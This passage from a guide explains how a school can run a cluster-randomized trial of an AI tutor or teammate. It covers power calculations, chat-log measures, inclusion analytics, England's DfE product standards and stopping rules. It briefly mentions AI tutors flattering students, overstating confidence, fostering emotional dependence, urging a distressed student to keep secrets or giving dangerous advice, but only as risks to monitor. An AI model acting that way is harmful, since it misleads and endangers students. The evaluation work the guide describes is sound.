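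Satisfaction surveys are easy to run but are a poor test of an AI tutor or teammate. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten recent papers that tested language-model systems with real students and found that nine relied on satisfaction and on students' own reports of what they had learned. It also scored 100 chats between students and ChatGPT for how far the students were trying to understand rather than get answers. The scores had no relationship with how satisfied students were (r = −0.02), though 100 chats may be too few to reveal a weak link. Scores on practice done with the AI are an even worse test, because they include the AI's work.

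### Which sections go without the tutor

The department should choose six of its 12 sections at random to use the tutor. If instructors volunteered, the most enthusiastic ones would have the tutor, and their students might have done better anyway. Randomizing individual students would give a more precise answer, but students in the same room share what the tutor tells them, and an instructor may teach differently once half the class has it. Where one instructor teaches two sections, the department can toss a coin to decide which gets the tutor, so that the instructor's grading and teaching affect both sections equally.

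The department should then compare all the students in the six tutor sections, including those who never opened the tutor, with all the students in the other six. Statisticians call this an "intention to treat" analysis, and the Youth Endowment Fund's *YEF Analysis Guidance* (2026), written for trials of programmes for young people, lists it among its key principles. Comparing the tutor's users with everyone else would undo the randomization.

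An AI teammate takes fewer resources to test because the department can randomly assign an AI to half the groups within each section, so that differences between sections cancel out. Every group should have the same number of students, unlike in the mountain-rescue experiment.

### What clustering costs

The 30 students in a section have the same instructor, timetable and classmates, so their scores are similar. Each extra student from that section therefore adds less information than a student from another section would. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in scores that lies between sections. It is 0.10 in this example.

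The design effect shows how much information the trial loses:

design effect = 1 + (students per section − 1) × intraclass correlation = 1 + 29 × 0.10 = 3.9

The department's 360 students are therefore worth only about 92 independent ones (360 ÷ 3.9). With half the sections on each side, the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect is:

2.8 × √(4 × design effect ÷ number of students) = 2.8 × √(4 × 3.9 ÷ 360) ≈ 0.58 SD

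The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80 percent power. Power of 80 percent means that if the tutor has an effect of this size, the trial has an 80 percent chance of finding it.

| Sections of 30 | Students | Worth as many independent students as | Smallest detectable effect | With a good pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 360 | 92 | 0.58 SD | 0.41 SD |
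| 30 | 900 | 231 | 0.37 SD | 0.26 SD |
| 102 | 3,060 | 785 | 0.20 SD | 0.14 SD |

A loss of 0.58 SD would move an average student from the 50th to about the 28th percentile. Few tutors are likely to do that much damage, so a 12-section trial will usually miss the harm a tutor does. If the tutor caused the 0.19 SD loss that unrestricted GPT-4 caused in Turkey, the trial would have only about a 15 percent chance of detecting it. Even a 30-section trial can reliably detect only a loss about as large as the one reported in Maryland.

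The department should therefore report the confidence interval for the difference, not just whether the difference was significant. Even if the two sets of sections score exactly the same, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of about 0.41 SD to an equal gain, so "we found no harm" would be true but misleading.

Larger sections hardly improve the study's ability to detect an effect. With 60 students in each of the 12 sections, the smallest detectable effect falls only from 0.58 to 0.55 SD, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few sections. Doubling the number of sections instead lowers it to 0.41 SD.

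The smallest effect the trial can detect also depends on the intraclass correlation, which the department has to guess. At 0.05, a trial with 12 sections could detect an effect of 0.46 SD, but at 0.20 it could detect only effects of 0.77 SD or more. Schools that sort students into sections by ability should expect a high value. The department can estimate its own from last year's scores and should publish the result, as the Youth Endowment Fund recommends, so that other schools can use it in planning. A manual by 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, gives the formulas and comes with a free online calculator. With only 12 sections, the analysis also needs a small-sample correction, which raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.58 to about 0.65 SD.

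### What a pretest adds

A test at the start of term lets the department adjust for much of the difference between students that existed before the tutor was introduced. If the pretest accounts for half the variation in later scores, both between and within sections, the smallest detectable effect falls by about 30 percent (last column of the table). With 12 sections, that is as large an improvement as adding 12 more. Last year's mathematics marks may work nearly as well and take no class time.

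The pretest also shows whether the coin toss produced two similar sets of sections. With six on each side, it may easily not have.

### What a small school can do

A school with four sections cannot run a useful trial of this kind. One alternative is for half the sections to use the tutor only in the first unit and the other half only in the second. Each section then serves as its own comparison, and stable differences between sections cancel out. If a fifth of the variation between sections and half of the variation between students within them changes from unit to unit, 12 alternating sections could detect an effect of about 0.21 SD, compared with 0.58 SD for 12 sections that don't alternate. Four alternating sections would still give only a rough answer.

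Alternating AI access between units works for studying learning within a unit. It is a poor way to study harm that builds up, such as growing reliance on the tutor or a slow loss of contact with classmates, because the effects of one unit carry over into the next. Students who get used to AI help in one unit may also turn to their own chatbots in the next.

Several schools can also pool their results by agreeing on the same tutor, test and dates, with each school randomizing its own sections. The analysis still needs to account for how students are grouped into sections. *Does the classroom level matter*, a review of school trials, reports that ignoring clustering within schools can badly reduce a trial's power to detect an effect.

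Schools in England can also join a trial that someone else runs, for free. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, from November 2026, invites state secondary schools to join randomized trials planned for spring and summer 2027. One will compare Gemini's Guided Learning mode with the usual homework support in Year 9 mathematics over six weeks, in up to 51 schools. Another, in up to 63 schools, will compare revision with a guided chatbot, a standard chatbot and no AI, then test Year 10 pupils unaided one to two weeks later. The third, in up to 20 schools, will test what Year 9 pupils remember of biology after about three weeks and whether they can tell when to hand a task to AI. The trials will not show whether a different tutor with its own prompt is safe.

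### What the chat logs can show

If the tutored sections do worse, the tutor's logs can help explain why. Kobler and colleagues designed six measures for this purpose and applied them to 500 conversations (12,650 messages) from university courses in science and computing. The conversations came from five tools. Four were optional and meant to teach with hints and questions, and the fifth was an unrestricted assistant that students in a computer science course could use for all their work.

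The measures cover how much students engage in real conversation, whether they seek understanding or answers, how often they resist the tutor's guidance, how often their questions come from assignments, whether their behaviour changes under exam pressure, and how unevenly they spread their use over the term. A teacher can work out the resistance score by hand. Suppose the tutor gives Jonas ten hints. He works with six, ignores three and demands the answer once. A demand counts as one and an ignored hint as a half, so his score is (1 + 1.5) ÷ 10 = 0.25.

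Students were mainly seeking answers in 92 percent of conversations with the unrestricted assistant, compared with 66.5 percent of those with the guided tools. The conversation score was still slightly higher for the unrestricted assistant, since a long, lively chat can be a series of requests for solutions. But the tools were used in different courses, with different students and assignments, so the comparison can't show that the lack of restrictions caused the answer-seeking.

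Students in one biochemistry course used two AI tutors during the term. The first asked questions but gave an answer if students pressed it. The second, used later in the term, withheld answers until students showed understanding. Conversations grew from 9 to 14.5 messages on average, and resistance roughly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.33. A department that tracked only conversation length would have called the stricter tutor a success. Part of the extra resistance may have come from end-of-term pressure.

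Judging each message separately works better than judging whole conversations. When GPT-5 rated whether students were seeking understanding, it matched a human rater's category 72 percent of the time for individual exchanges but only 19 percent of the time for whole conversations. A student may first ask for the answer and later ask a thoughtful question, and a single rating doesn't show that change.

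Software was much worse at detecting homework. For a tool that offered practice on past exam questions, the software flagged 72 percent of conversations as assignment-related, while human raters found 7 percent. Such flags are too unreliable to justify accusing a student. The paper's abstract also reports that students asked for solutions to assignment questions word for word, but human raters saw no sign of dependence on assignments in 81 percent of the conversations they read.

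Kobler and colleagues chose the weights in their measures from their own teaching experience and did not link any score to learning. A low score may be appropriate. For example, the past-exam tool scored lowest for seeking understanding because students used it to test themselves, as intended. The logs also leave out students who never open the tutor and everything students do on other chatbots. The logs can help explain a fall in test scores, but they can't replace the test.

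Teachers should tell students before the trial that staff will read the logs, and should remove names where possible. Kobler and colleagues warn that schools could use such measures for surveillance, and that the scores may be unfair to students with learning disabilities or a different first language.

### Reading exclusion from group talk

A test of an AI teammate should examine the whole group's conversation. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (Choi and Nixon, 2026) proposes "inclusion analytics", which look for exclusion in what group members write instead of asking them about it afterwards. The measures cover who gets to speak, whether others return a member's politeness, and whose ideas the group takes up.

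The measure of who speaks runs from 0, when everyone contributes equally, to 1, when one member does all the talking. For a group of three, it equals the largest share minus the smallest. If Felix writes 300 words, Dana 240 and Ruth 60, their shares are 50, 40 and 10 percent, and the score is 0.40. (The formula as printed in the paper gives half this value, but its results make sense only on the full scale.)

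Choi and Nixon tested the measures on 37 all-human teams and 37 teams of two students and an AI, apparently the same teams as in Choi's earlier survival-ranking experiment. A lower score means more balanced participation. By message count, the teams with an AI were slightly more balanced than the human teams (0.20 against 0.28, p = 0.06), but by word count they were much less balanced (0.64 against 0.39). A department should therefore count words. It should also calculate the score for the students alone, since an AI that contributes many words raises the score even if the students contribute equally.

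The other measures are less reliable. To see whose ideas a group takes up, the software checks how similar the next four messages are in meaning to a member's message, and subtracts the similarity that comes from everyone discussing the same task. It also counts phrases of agreement in the next three messages, giving less weight to later ones. Choi and Nixon had a language model write 50 conversations in which the group ignored one member's ideas. Neither score clearly distinguished that member from the others, because a reply that rejects an idea is similar to it in meaning, and "yeah" counts as agreement whatever it refers to. The list of phrases also includes the word "agree", so "I don't agree" would count as support.

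In the real teams, students' ideas got more uptake than the AI's, but this doesn't show that the method can find an excluded student. Choi and Nixon present their work as an early step. For now, a teacher can measure the balance of words automatically and check the uptake of ideas by reading the transcript and marking whether the group answered, used or passed over each idea. If the group passed over most of Ruth's ideas in several sessions, that deserves attention even if she wrote as much as Felix.

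### Groups of students, repeated sessions and changes to the system

Before the trial starts, the department should choose two or three groups to check separately, such as students with weak earlier marks or those still learning the language of instruction. Results for these groups will be less precise, but if a group makes up a third of every section, the smallest effect the 12-section trial can detect rises only from 0.58 to about 0.70 SD. A worrying result for one group is a reason to look more closely at those students, but it isn't enough for a firm conclusion about the tutor.

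The trial should last several weeks. Students' first reactions may come from novelty, and in the five-week study of Alex Ivy, the teams whose collaboration improved were those with the less popular agent. The department should measure at fixed points and compare the trend in the tutored sections with that in the others.

Someone should also keep a dated record of the tutor's model, full prompt, settings and any outages. Ideally nothing changes during the trial, but a supplier may replace the model without telling anyone, and the results would then average the effects of two tutors. To detect this, a member of staff can send the tutor the same 20 messages every Monday, including a few that confidently give a wrong answer, and compare its replies with the previous week's. If the replies change markedly, the department should note the date and analyse the weeks before and after it separately.

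### What official standards ask of a product

A school can ask a supplier some questions before running a trial. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards for England, updated in January 2026, now cover the effects of AI products on learners' thinking, emotions and relationships. The standards are guidance, mainly for developers and suppliers.

The department wants developers to "make every effort to mitigate the potential for cognitive deskilling". It expects products not to give final answers or complete worked examples by default, to start with hints, and to "only show a full solution after a genuine learner attempt". These rules resemble the prompt for GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial. The department also expects products to tell teachers how often learners try to get the system to do their thinking for them and how often they succeed.

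The Department for Education expects products to "remind users that AI cannot replace real human relationships", for example by suggesting that the student ask a classmate or teacher. It also expects products to have time limits that learners cannot bypass, to avoid prompting learners to talk about personal matters, and to alert the school's safeguarding lead to signs of emotional dependence. In a separate section on manipulation, it rules out "sycophancy and flattery", "absolute, or unjustified confidence" and pressure to conform.

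Some of these expectations conflict with the way researchers have built AI teammates. Products should avoid names, avatars and phrases such as "I think" that suggest a person, except in a short role play with a clear teaching purpose. Alex Ivy and Clever Lamarr would probably not meet this standard if used for a whole term. A school in England that wants such an agent would be safer calling it something like "Discussion prompt" and having it ask questions without referring to itself.

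The standards mostly concern how a product behaves, not whether students learn, but they expect developers to support their claims with robust evidence and to publish a plan for assessing the product's impact on children's development, with outcome measures and review dates. A school should ask to see the plan and check whether any of the measures is an unaided test. The standards also expect developers to test new versions and models before release, so a school can reasonably ask for notice when the model changes.

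Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools in schools do not yet meet the updated standards. In November 2026 the government proposed a certification scheme. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the Department for Education will run it and that ministers may legally require companies to take part if few join. According to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), the proposals cover AI tutors and would require companies to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

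A certificate may depend more on a company's documents than on how its product behaves. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms, argued in written evidence to Parliament that document checks do not test whether systems are safe in real conditions, and called for independent audits. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Microsoft made its own safety and privacy commitments for school AI in the United States in late 2026, but a company's pledge is weaker than a public standard. Neither a certificate nor a pledge can replace a school's own trial, because the effect on learning also depends on the assignments, the marks and the teacher.

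### Stopping rules

The department should write down before the trial which results would make it pause or stop, because staff who have spent months on a tutor will find reasons to dismiss a bad result. The rules below are for the 12-section example, and the thresholds are a matter of judgement.

| What the department sees | When it looks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tutored sections 0.3 SD or more behind on a closed-book quiz | Once, in week 5 | Pauses the tutor |
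| Completion of coursework 10 percentage points below the other sections, two weeks running | Every week from week 3 | Moves one neglected activity into class; pauses the tutor if the gap remains two weeks later |
| Tutored students accept more planted errors than the others, by 15 points or more | At the end | Does not renew the tutor without changes |
| Belonging falls by half a point more than in the other sections | Mid-term and at the end | Pauses an AI teammate; restores group work or office hours alongside a tutor |
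| The AI encourages a distressed student to keep a secret, or gives dangerous advice | At any time | Switches it off for everyone the same day |

The rule for the quiz will sometimes be wrong. If the tutor has no effect, the tutored sections will still fall at least 0.3 SD behind by chance about 7 percent of the time. If the tutor really lowers scores by 0.4 SD, the rule will detect the harm about 68 percent of the time. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real harm. Since pausing a tutor for a few weeks does little harm, the department should accept some false alarms. But it should check the quiz results only once, because each extra check adds another chance of pausing the tutor for no reason.

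A gain in week 5 is no reason to give the tutor to every section before the delayed test.

The head of department should give the rules to a colleague who did not choose the tutor and have that colleague decide whether a threshold has been crossed. If use of the tutor ends early, all 12 sections should still take the delayed test so the department can find out how much harm the tutor did and whether students recovered.
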